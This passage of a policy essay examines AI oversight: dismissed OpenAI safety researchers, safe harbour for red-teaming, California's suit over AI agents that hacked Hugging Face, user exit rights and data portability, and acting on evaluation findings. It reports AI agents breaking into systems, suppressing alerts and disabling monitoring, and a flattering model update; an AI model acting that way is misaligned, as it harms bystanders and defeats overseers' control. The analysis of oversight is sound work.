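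Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put the reason in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang it had fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She replied that the access was left over from earlier work, that she had asked the company to remove it and that she had reported the latest mistake herself. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

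OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an evaluation group, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. METR declined to comment.

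OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. It may have good reasons, since explaining how somebody leaked a secret can reveal the secret. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi finds the researchers more believable because of OpenAI's history. He points to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. His case is some reason to be suspicious of OpenAI but doesn't settle the newer one.

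Whoever is right, if other employees don't know which conversations got their colleagues fired, their safest choice is to have none. Wang said she feared that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An embedded evaluator's right to interview staff is of little use if they are afraid to speak openly.

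SB 53 would probably not protect a conversation with METR, but it might protect what the researchers told their superiors. Balesni had talked to a board member and a senior executive about a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Korbak had been raising similar concerns for months. But they would have to convince a court that they were reporting a "specific and substantial danger", which is difficult when the warning is about future designs.

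The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has partly done this. When it announced METR's access in October, it said that employees should share information with METR, except in some categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). With a rule like this, employees know what they may share. But whether a model's reasoning stays readable can depend on its architecture, so the exception may cover what most worried the OpenAI researchers. A better rule would let employees describe any loss of oversight, for example that a new model no longer writes out its intermediate steps, while keeping the design secret.

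A law could add two protections. Employees could speak in confidence to any evaluator the scheme assigned to their company. And if a developer dismissed someone who had dealt with an evaluator in the past year, it would have to give written reasons and show its evidence to an independent reviewer, who could uphold a justified dismissal without making public any confidential information involved.

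### Safe harbour for outside researchers

Outside researchers risk losing access to a company's models, rather than a job there. Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try to bypass them to test whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent. The company can close their accounts or, in principle, sue. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could produce near-copies of film stills.

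In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows the companies' rules for reporting flaws. Several hundred people signed a letter supporting the proposal. An independent body, such as a university, could vet applicants to keep out people who pose as researchers to get dangerous information, such as how to make a nerve agent. Suspended researchers could appeal.

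Companies have adopted only part of this. Several of the largest, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws properly. For dangerous model behaviour, they have preferred bounties. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a method of defeating its safeguards across many dangerous topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 in a similar contest on biology and required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research in January 2026, but adopting it is voluntary.

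Bounties are useful for finding flaws, but the company chooses what is tested and often decides whether the findings become public. A safe harbour would let researchers study problems the company would rather ignore. US law doesn't provide one. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law, but this may not cover research on a chatbot that encourages self-harm, which may not count as a security flaw. In October 2024 the Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, largely because the obstacle to that research was companies' control over accounts rather than the ban. A law could fix this by requiring companies to offer a safe harbour as a condition of selling a frontier model.

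### People who have been harmed, and those who might be

Hugging Face could detect an intrusion and had the staff to investigate it, but a small library or clinic might never notice one. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations they affected, KJZZ reports. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. This is a good policy, but OpenAI can change it at any time. A legal duty to notify victims within a few days would be safer.

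People who only face a higher risk are in a worse position. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a seat belt protects the person wearing it, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. So millions of people may share a serious complaint that none of them can take to court.

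### Rival developers

Rivals understand the technology and have the money to argue about it for years, but they also gain if a competitor's launch is late. Elon Musk's long dispute with OpenAI illustrates both points. Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, sued over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit. OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). A jury later rejected his case.

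But the trial made new evidence public. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, used it to ask California's attorney general to revisit the agreement that had let OpenAI restructure. A selfish complaint can therefore be useful. A scheme should accept evidence from rivals, publish who supplied it and make rivals pay the costs of any complaint they bring in bad faith. Rivals shouldn't vote on the outcome or see the other company's confidential files.

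### Civil-society groups and the cost of criticism

The Musk dispute also drew in smaller critics in 2025, when OpenAI sent subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents, to groups that had criticised its restructuring. A sheriff's deputy brought one to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which helped to draft SB 53, as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife. In an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project received a nearly identical demand, which covered his communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees.

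Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were behind its critics and that using a sheriff was standard procedure. Both groups deny that Musk funds them. Asking about funding was reasonable, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed messages to lawmakers about a bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

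Many states have laws that let people get lawsuits meant to silence them dismissed quickly. These laws generally don't stop a subpoena in somebody else's lawsuit, so the recipient has to hire a lawyer to fight it. The legal fees could use up a good part of the year's budget for a group with five employees. A legal defence fund would help, and so would a rule that a developer must pay both sides' costs when a court finds its subpoena excessive.

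The groups' other problem is standing to sue. Charity law generally leaves the attorney general to enforce a nonprofit's duties, so critics of OpenAI's restructuring could petition him but could not enforce those duties themselves. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's Supreme Court relaxed this requirement in 2023 by accepting that an organisation loses money if its staff have to spend time counteracting the practice.

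In November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organisation, and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under that law, seeking a court order rather than damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents beyond Hugging Face, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the court accepts that these groups have standing, other organisations will have a way to bring similar cases without persuading a prosecutor to act.

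### California's suit against OpenAI

Prosecutors have the legal power to demand documents and don't have to show that they have suffered a loss. In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court.

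Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public with promises of strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. He wants the court to order OpenAI to install monitoring and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

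If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This is trivial for OpenAI, but courts can also count each misleading communication as a separate violation, which is how Johnson & Johnson came to owe California about $302 million over its pelvic mesh implants. Even so, the court order would probably matter more than the money.

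Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI, including the figure of more than 80 incidents. Boone reports that Bonta, the California Attorney General, also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also quotes a warning by current and former employees of a "meaningful risk" that AI progress leads to an irreversible loss of control. The state pleads its facts "on information and belief", which means it has yet to prove them.

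This discourages developers from keeping good records and from investigating and publishing their own failures, because doing so gives prosecutors evidence. The claim about misleading the public similarly discourages safety promises, because the easiest way to avoid breaking a promise is not to make one. Courts and legislators could reduce the problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than promptly reported failures.

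OpenAI disputes the case, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Its lawyers may well argue that a nuisance law made for things like blocked roads and polluted rivers doesn't fit AI testing. A long case would leave the public waiting for information. Bonta's office has appealed for informants, so protecting employees is important to the prosecution too.

Other states are acting as well, and several independent prosecutors are harder to pressure than one. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack in August. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. *How State AG Suits Target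 AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued on 14 October over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to children and other vulnerable users.

State attorneys general are still politicians with local interests to consider. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI despite these interests, but a successor might not.

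### A public advocate

Electricity regulation has a solution for complaints that many people share but nobody can afford to pursue. Suppose a company asks to raise prices by $3 a month for four million households. The company will pay for excellent lawyers because it stands to gain $144 million a year, but no household will hire one over a loss of $36. Many US states therefore fund an advocate to argue for the customers. California's Public Advocates Office has its own budget and can demand records from the utilities. The state also has utilities reimburse outside groups for lawyers and experts if the groups contribute substantially to a decision.

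An advocate for AI oversight could work in a similar way:

1. It receives the evaluator's full report and evidence on the same day as the regulator.
2. It can question the developer and the evaluator, and commission a test of its own.
3. It can ask for a rerun, argue against a pass and take the regulator to court.
4. The levy on developers pays for it, along with grants to outside groups whose evidence proves useful.
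5. Its director serves a fixed term under the same conflict-of-interest rule as benchmark authors.

The comparison is imperfect because electricity customers mostly agree that they want reliable power and lower bills. With AI, some people want better medical tools as soon as possible, while others would accept years of delay to avoid a disaster. An advocate that tried to represent everyone might say nothing useful. It seems better to have the advocate make the best case for caution, since the developer will already be making the case for release.

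Giving the advocate the evidence at the start also answers most of the objection about delay. The advocate can then prepare its objections during a 30-day review, for example, and a firm deadline stops it from prolonging the review. The objection is stronger for court challenges, which can take years.

Leaks are harder to prevent, because each extra reader adds some risk. If each person with access to a dangerous file has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five readers and 18% with twenty:

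1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05 and 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Two or three of the advocate's staff could therefore inspect the most dangerous material at the developer's site, while everyone else worked from a summary. This is another reason to have a small professional office, rather than a large committee, read secret files.

### Published dissents, seats and user councils

Publishing dissents requires almost no resources. In November 2020, none of the US Food and Drug Administration's eleven outside advisers endorsed the main evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The agency approved the drug anyway in 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. Their disagreement with the agency was public, so another institution with its own power could use it. Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, later restricted coverage largely to patients in clinical trials. An AI evaluator's staff and a standards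 body's board should be able to publish dissents too, with dangerous details removed.

Affected groups could also have seats on the board. One hospital administrator among twelve industry experts can easily end up with little influence, so such members need staff, access to the evidence and enough votes to put an item on the agenda. Outside organisations should nominate them, because a board that picks its own critics will tend to pick agreeable ones.

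User councils are cheaper and can include more people, but they are easier to ignore. Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies and promised to obey the result if 30% of active users took part. The last vote was on a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. About 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the changes. Facebook had around a billion users, so some 300 million would have had to vote for the result to be binding, and the company went ahead with the changes.

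Britain's Financial Services Consumer Panel has a more modest power that seems to suit a user council better. The law requires the financial regulator to set up the panel, consider its recommendations and publish responses. For AI, the law could let a council require a written answer within 30 days and pass an unsatisfactory answer to the public advocate, who could take the matter to court.

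## Giving users a legal way to leave

A developer has more reason to answer a user council properly if its users could easily go elsewhere. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these two kinds of pressure voice, which means staying with an organisation and trying to change it, for example by complaining, and exit, which means switching to a competitor or doing without.

The threat of exit can discipline a provider if leaving is easy. Suppose a developer has 10 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and it could save $50 million a year by cutting its safety testing. Suppose also that the cut would make 4% of subscribers, or 400,000 people, want to leave.

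Lost revenue if all of them can leave = 400,000 × $240 = $96m

Lost revenue if a quarter of them can leave = 100,000 × $240 = $24m

In the first case, cutting testing costs the developer more than it saves, so a developer that expects this will keep testing and nobody has to leave. In the second case, the cut leaves the developer $26 million better off.

Hirschman started from a case where exit had failed. Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers who might have complained most effectively had switched to lorries and public money covered the losses. An AI developer with patient investors could likewise lose its most critical customers without having to improve. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) therefore want anyone to be able to leave, but enough users to stay because they trust that they can raise concerns.

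### What a user has to take along

Someone who has used an AI model for a year may have a lot to move:

| What the user has | What can move | What usually stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The text, as a downloaded file | The ability to continue them where they stopped |
| Stored memory | Facts the user can see and copy | Conclusions the system does not display |
| Custom instructions | All of the text | The old model's way of following them |
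| Fine-tuned model | The training examples | The trained model itself, if it is closed |
| Agents | Instructions and the user's own code | Permissions and tools specific to the provider |
| Integrations with other software | Connections that use a shared standard | Connections built for one provider |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let individuals download their chats. Memory, which is what a chatbot keeps about a user between conversations, is harder to move. Anthropic began letting people bring in memories from ChatGPT and Gemini in October 2025, but people did this by copying text from one chatbot to the other, so anything the old chatbot left out of that text could be missed.

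A fine-tuned model is one that a customer has trained further on its own examples. With a closed model, the developer normally keeps the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A customer who leaves therefore has to pay for new training elsewhere, and the new model will behave somewhat differently.

Agents are easier to move if they connect to other software through a shared standard, such as the Model Context Protocol that Anthropic released in 2024 and its main competitors later adopted. Testing them can still take longer than copying them. If a law firm moves 200 automated tasks and 90% work immediately with the new model, 20 still need repairs. The firm has to check all 200 tasks to find those 20, and repairing them at two days each takes 40 working days.

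### What the law covers

Four laws show how far existing rights go. The table distinguishes chatbots from application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a business's own software send requests to a model.

| Law | AI chatbots | Model APIs | Main gaps | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20 | Yes | Personal data only | Inferred data and companies' own records | May 2018 |
| EU Data Act, switching rules | Unclear, probably not ordinary subscriptions | Probably | Trade secrets and equal performance | September 2025 |
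| EU Digital Markets Act | Only if part of a designated service | Only if part of a designated service | Providers that are not "gatekeepers" | March 2024 for the first gatekeepers |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Yes, for larger businesses | Personal data only | Companies' own records | January 2020 |

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another company. The first company normally has a month to respond, and it must send the data directly to the other company only where this is technically feasible.

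For a chatbot, the GDPR's right to data portability covers personal data in the user's prompts, uploaded files and custom instructions. Guidance from EU regulators extends the right to data that a company observes, such as usage logs, but not to conclusions it draws. A user who writes "I'm a vegetarian" should therefore be able to transfer that statement, but may not be able to transfer a stored note that they seem anxious about money. The user can probably get a copy of the note under the broader right of access in Article 15, though not necessarily in a format that another chatbot can use.

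*Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) argues that portability rules like these still mainly serve the companies holding the data. It proposes that people keep their data in a personal store they control. A chatbot could read its memory of a user from that store, and the user could leave by withdrawing its access. Co-author Paulius Jurcys co-founded the personal-data company Prifina, so he has a stake in the idea. A personal store still seems better than asking a provider for a copy after the relationship has gone wrong, but providers would have to agree to use it.

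The Data Act's switching rules help businesses more. Under the central duty, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, providers must remove obstacles that stop customers from moving to a similar service or their own hardware, or from using several providers at once. Providers can require at most two months' notice. They then normally have 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if they show that 30 days is technically unfeasible.

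It is less certain whether the rules cover AI services. They apply to services that give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of configurable computing resources. BCLP's *Key implications for cloud service providers* notes that not all software sold over the internet qualifies. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Data processing services and provider switching* excludes music and video streaming, where customers use only a function that data processing makes possible.

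Oxford Law Blogs argues that a model API for businesses is difficult to exclude from the Data Act, because the customer sets it up without help, pays by usage and is in substance buying computing power. An ordinary chatbot subscription looks more like music streaming, since the subscriber pays for answers. The courts may have to settle this. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) warns that its replies are not authoritative.

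A covered customer can take the data it put in or generated, but not the provider's trade secrets. Fine-tuned models could cause disputes because their weights combine the customer's training with the developer's model. Only providers of basic infrastructure have to help the customer achieve comparable results after it leaves, and a model API probably does not count as basic infrastructure.

From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* points out that they can still charge for ending a contract early. Suppose a company signs a three-year contract at €20,000 a month and leaves after one year. If the penalty is a quarter of the remaining payments, it owes

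0.25 × 24 × €20,000 = €120,000

The cloud company OVHcloud, which would gain from easier switching, thinks the larger obstacles are technical, such as proprietary data formats and staff who know only one system. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says the law leaves unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only have its data moved.

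The Digital Markets Act gives users stronger portability, including continuous, real-time access to data they provide or generate. But it binds only "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates, and only for the services named in each designation. The Act's list of possible services includes search engines, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but has no separate category for AI chatbots. The first designations, in September 2023, included no virtual assistants. A chatbot could qualify as a virtual assistant if it gives access to other services, and AI features inside a designated search engine may fall under the rules for that engine. The Act does not cover a standalone chatbot or model API until the Commission designates it.

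California's privacy law gives residents a right similar to Article 20 of the GDPR. Within 45 days of a request, a business must normally give them the personal information it obtained from them, in a portable format where technically feasible. Many other states have comparable laws. Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, went further by requiring services to exchange data through open standards, but it was written for social media. A US company that wants to move its agents or fine-tuned model generally has to rely on its contract.

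### What the EU's 2026 amendments would change

The European Commission has proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its AI part is already law, but the part on the GDPR and the Data Act is not. The EU's member governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but this is only a mandate for negotiations (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing rights continue to apply until the institutions agree on a final text.

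Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the Data Act's switching rules currently make no exception for small providers. The governments' text would add one for contracts signed by 12 September 2025, unless the provider sells basic infrastructure. Another would cover services from the same period that a provider has mostly adapted to one customer, which could include some large companies' AI systems. According to Greenberg Traurig, the rules on switching fees would still apply to both groups, but the text would expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving early.

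The GDPR changes could make data requests easier to refuse. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many nearly identical requests only to harm a company. Refusing such requests seems reasonable, as long as companies do not treat an organised campaign of individual requests as abuse.

Another change might affect portability indirectly. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, drawing on the privacy group noyb, which opposes the amendment, reports that AI companies would generally be presumed to have a "legitimate interest" in processing personal data. The right to portability in Article 20 applies only when a company relies on consent or a contract, so a provider could argue that it does not cover data processed under the new provision. A chatbot's basic service would probably still rest on a contract, but Parliament could remove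 the doubt by extending Article 20 to any data a person has given an AI service.

### The #Keep4o protest

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o.

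About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some people had named their chatbot, including one who wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". These users could have downloaded their conversations, but that would not have restored their access to the model.

Lai also found that posts about losing a choice were more likely to make claims about rights, consent or fair treatment: 27.7% did, against 14.9% of other posts. The difference was largest for posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", 16 of 31 of which made such claims. The same language was not clearly linked to expressions of grief or betrayal.

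Lai argues that the users turned to voice because exit was closed to them. They relied on ChatGPT and thought of their companion as inseparable from a model that only OpenAI controlled. This is plausible, but the data do not test it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and a hashtag that means "keep this model" attracts people who want to stay. Those who had quietly moved to a competitor would have had little reason to use it. At least one person in the sample considered leaving, writing that it might be time to get used to Gemini.

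The protest worked only for a while. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that very few users still chose it. Lai suggests planning for a model's retirement, for instance with archives, optional access to old versions or ways to carry parts of a relationship to a new model.

### Export from AI "resurrection" services

Services that imitate dead people or pets show what happens when there is little pressure to make leaving easy. Their customers upload photographs, messages or voice recordings that they may never be able to replace. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, examined the public pages of 93 systems:

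| Export described on public pages | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 | 16% |
| Partial | 53 | 57% |
| None | 25 | 27% |

The 93 systems include ordinary online memorials and tools for copying a living person's voice or personality, as well as chatbots of the dead. One researcher did most of the coding. Nobody opened an account to test an export, so some services may offer more than their pages describe, but a customer deciding whether to upload a parent's voice messages would see the same pages.

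Shi and DiFranzo also distinguish getting the recordings back from keeping the interactive voice, which may depend on the provider's software. If the service closes, a customer with a perfect export can play the old messages but can't have another conversation. They also treat deletion separately, because a provider that deletes the material without exporting it can make a customer choose between staying and losing it.

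### Evidence that people leave

People sometimes leave a chatbot in large numbers. After OpenAI agreed in late February 2026 to supply the US military, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day, while downloads of Claude increased. This suggests many consumers can switch quickly over something they care about.

A jump in app uninstalls is weaker evidence that exit changes a developer's behaviour. Even a large percentage increase over a normal day can be a small share of users, and removing an app does not cancel a subscription or delete an account. Casual users also have less to move than a company with hundreds of agents. Better evidence would be the number of paying customers who left and were still away six months later.

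### People whom exit does not protect

Exit does not help bystanders such as Hugging Face, or people whose data a company used for training but who were never its customers. Employees may have no choice either. One #Keep4o user complained of being stuck on a workplace account without access to the old model.

Customers who leave may also find that the alternatives are no safer. Someone who left OpenAI over the July break-in could have moved to Anthropic and later learned that its models had broken into three companies. Leaving improves safety only if customers can tell which provider is safer, and for that they need the independent tests and incident reports that the earlier steps are meant to secure.

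Exit rights could even weaken safety, because they reward companies for giving customers whatever they want, and some customers want a model that refuses fewer requests. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the cut in safety testing also attracts 300,000 new subscribers because the company launches models sooner. The company then loses a net 100,000 customers, or $24 million a year, and the cut is profitable again even though everyone can leave freely. Stronger exit rights should therefore come with minimum safety rules for every provider.

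### When the provider ends the relationship

A user's right to leave an AI provider does not oblige the provider to keep serving them. Cursor is a tool that lets programmers write software with AI models from several companies. SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, bought it in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it planned to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, the longest notice its contract allowed, and would provide no new models before then.

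OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI cited earlier contract violations by Elon Musk's companies and said that its upcoming Astra model required more accountability. It acknowledged that the decision would affect developers most. The developers had no part in the dispute and had 76 days' notice.

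The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, will also get the GPT-6 models, including Astra. The agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, but the companies have not published them, so outsiders can't tell whether the protections address OpenAI's original concern.

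Data portability would not have helped much, because the programmers stood to lose access to a model rather than to their files. The possible damage was limited because Cursor already offered models from other companies and, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models through their own API keys. A business can protect itself similarly by regularly running its most important tasks on a second model.

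The law should let developers cut off customers who use a model for hacking or other serious misuse, and should allow immediate suspension in those cases or in a security emergency. In all other cases, it should require written reasons and a fixed notice period. Since 2020, EU law has required online marketplaces and app stores, in most cases, to give business users reasons and 30 days' notice before cutting them off. That regulation does not fit model suppliers well, and the Society for Computers & Law reports that the governments' Omnibus text would repeal parts of it, but its notice rule would be a useful starting point.

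### Open-weight models as a way out

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A user can run it on their own computers or choose among companies that host it. The developer can't withdraw downloaded copies, and a customer who fine-tunes the model can keep the result. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, the person who missed "Rui" could have found another host instead of asking OpenAI to reverse its decision.

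Running an open model yourself is the strongest form of exit if you can afford it. Large models need expensive hardware, and somebody has to maintain the software around them. Hosting companies can handle most of this, but their customers also need to be able to take their data elsewhere. An open model may also perform worse than the closed one it replaces, so users should test it on real work before relying on it.

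The same independence prevents the developer from controlling how people use the model. The developer can't close a criminal's account, watch for attacks or recall a version that turns out to be dangerous. Users can remove many safeguards by training the model a little further. Flaws that nobody exploits deliberately can also persist in users' copies. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively flattering, but it could not have withdrawn the update from copies running on other people's computers.

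The case for open weights therefore depends on what the model can do. If a model mainly drafts letters or keeps someone company, the benefit of a guaranteed exit probably outweighs the loss of control. If it can find and exploit unknown software flaws, users would get the benefit while bystanders bore much of the risk. Before release, an independent evaluator should test the model with its safeguards removed, against a threshold that the developer did not set. The evaluator should allow some margin for better tools and further training, because nobody can reverse the release.

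For models above the threshold, users' options for leaving have to be more limited. A developer could license several independent hosts to run a closed model under the same safeguards, which would protect customers if one host failed or raised its prices. It could also deposit a retired model with a trustee, who would keep it available through a licensed host for, say, two years. Customers would have time to move, while somebody could still monitor use and shut the model down. Neither arrangement helps someone who wants to escape the developer's rules altogether, but that seems acceptable for a dangerous model.

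### How to judge whether an exit right is real

Dobbe and colleagues ask whether users can withdraw fully, whether this carries any risk, whether competing products exist and what assurances users have about their data afterwards. Someone judging an AI provider could turn these into a practical test:

1. **Legal right:** Which law or contract term lets this user leave, and can the provider change it without the user's consent?
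2. **Coverage:** Does the right include memory, instructions, agents and fine-tuned models, or only conversations?
3. **Usable format:** Can a competitor's product import the files without the old provider's help?
4. **Alternative:** Does at least one other provider do the user's essential tasks well enough, and is there independent evidence about its safety?
5. **Cost:** What is the total, including early termination penalties, new training, testing and staff time?
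6. **Time:** Can the user keep the old service running until the new one works?
7. **Cut-off:** How much notice must the provider give before it closes an account or retires a model, and can the user still retrieve everything afterwards?
8. **Data left behind:** When will the provider delete the user's records, and has it already trained models on them? Deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has learned from it.
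9. **People without a choice:** Who depends on the service through an employer or another company, and who can act for them?
10. **Trial run:** Has anyone moved a real account and repeated its main tasks elsewhere? A regulator could do this every year with a random sample of volunteers and publish how long it took, what it cost and what they lost.

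## Deciding what follows from a finding, and who can appeal

Customers can leave a developer whose model fails a safety test, but their leaving won't stop the model from breaking into someone else's servers. An oversight scheme therefore has to set out what the developer must do after a bad result, and who can appeal if that requirement is wrong.

### Four consequences of a bad result

Suppose an evaluator finds, three weeks before launch, that a model will write working attack code for anyone who claims to be a student. The scheme could attach any of four consequences to this finding:

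| Consequence | What happens in the example | What a mistaken finding costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The evaluator reports the flaw, and the launch can go ahead | Damage to the developer's reputation, which a correction may not repair |
| Duty to respond | The developer must fix the flaw by a set date or explain publicly why it won't | Some staff time |
| Delay | The launch moves back 30 days for a repair and a retest | A month's sales |
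| Bar on release | Nobody may release the model until an authority agrees | All sales for as long as the bar lasts |

A delay and a bar both stop a company at first, but if the overseer does nothing, a delay runs out and a bar stays in place. Large mergers in the United States face a delay. The companies normally wait 30 days and may then go ahead unless the government asks for more information or sues. New drugs face a bar, because a company can't sell one until the FDA approves it. A slow overseer therefore lets dangerous models through under a delay and holds up safe ones under a bar.

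At present, the developer usually decides what follows from a finding. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a company decides on a release. The company also decides when to end that cycle.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

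The researchers narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might count as a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the developer. A response counted only if the developer had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

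Governments did not do much better. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 findings (about 19%) had some effect on policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the warnings. A company may have fixed a flaw without mentioning it, fixed it in the next model without crediting the evaluator, or had good reason to think the finding was mistaken. Companies had also had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 when the study came out. But even if they quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 of the 179, or 43%, would remain unfixed, and the public could not tell which ones.

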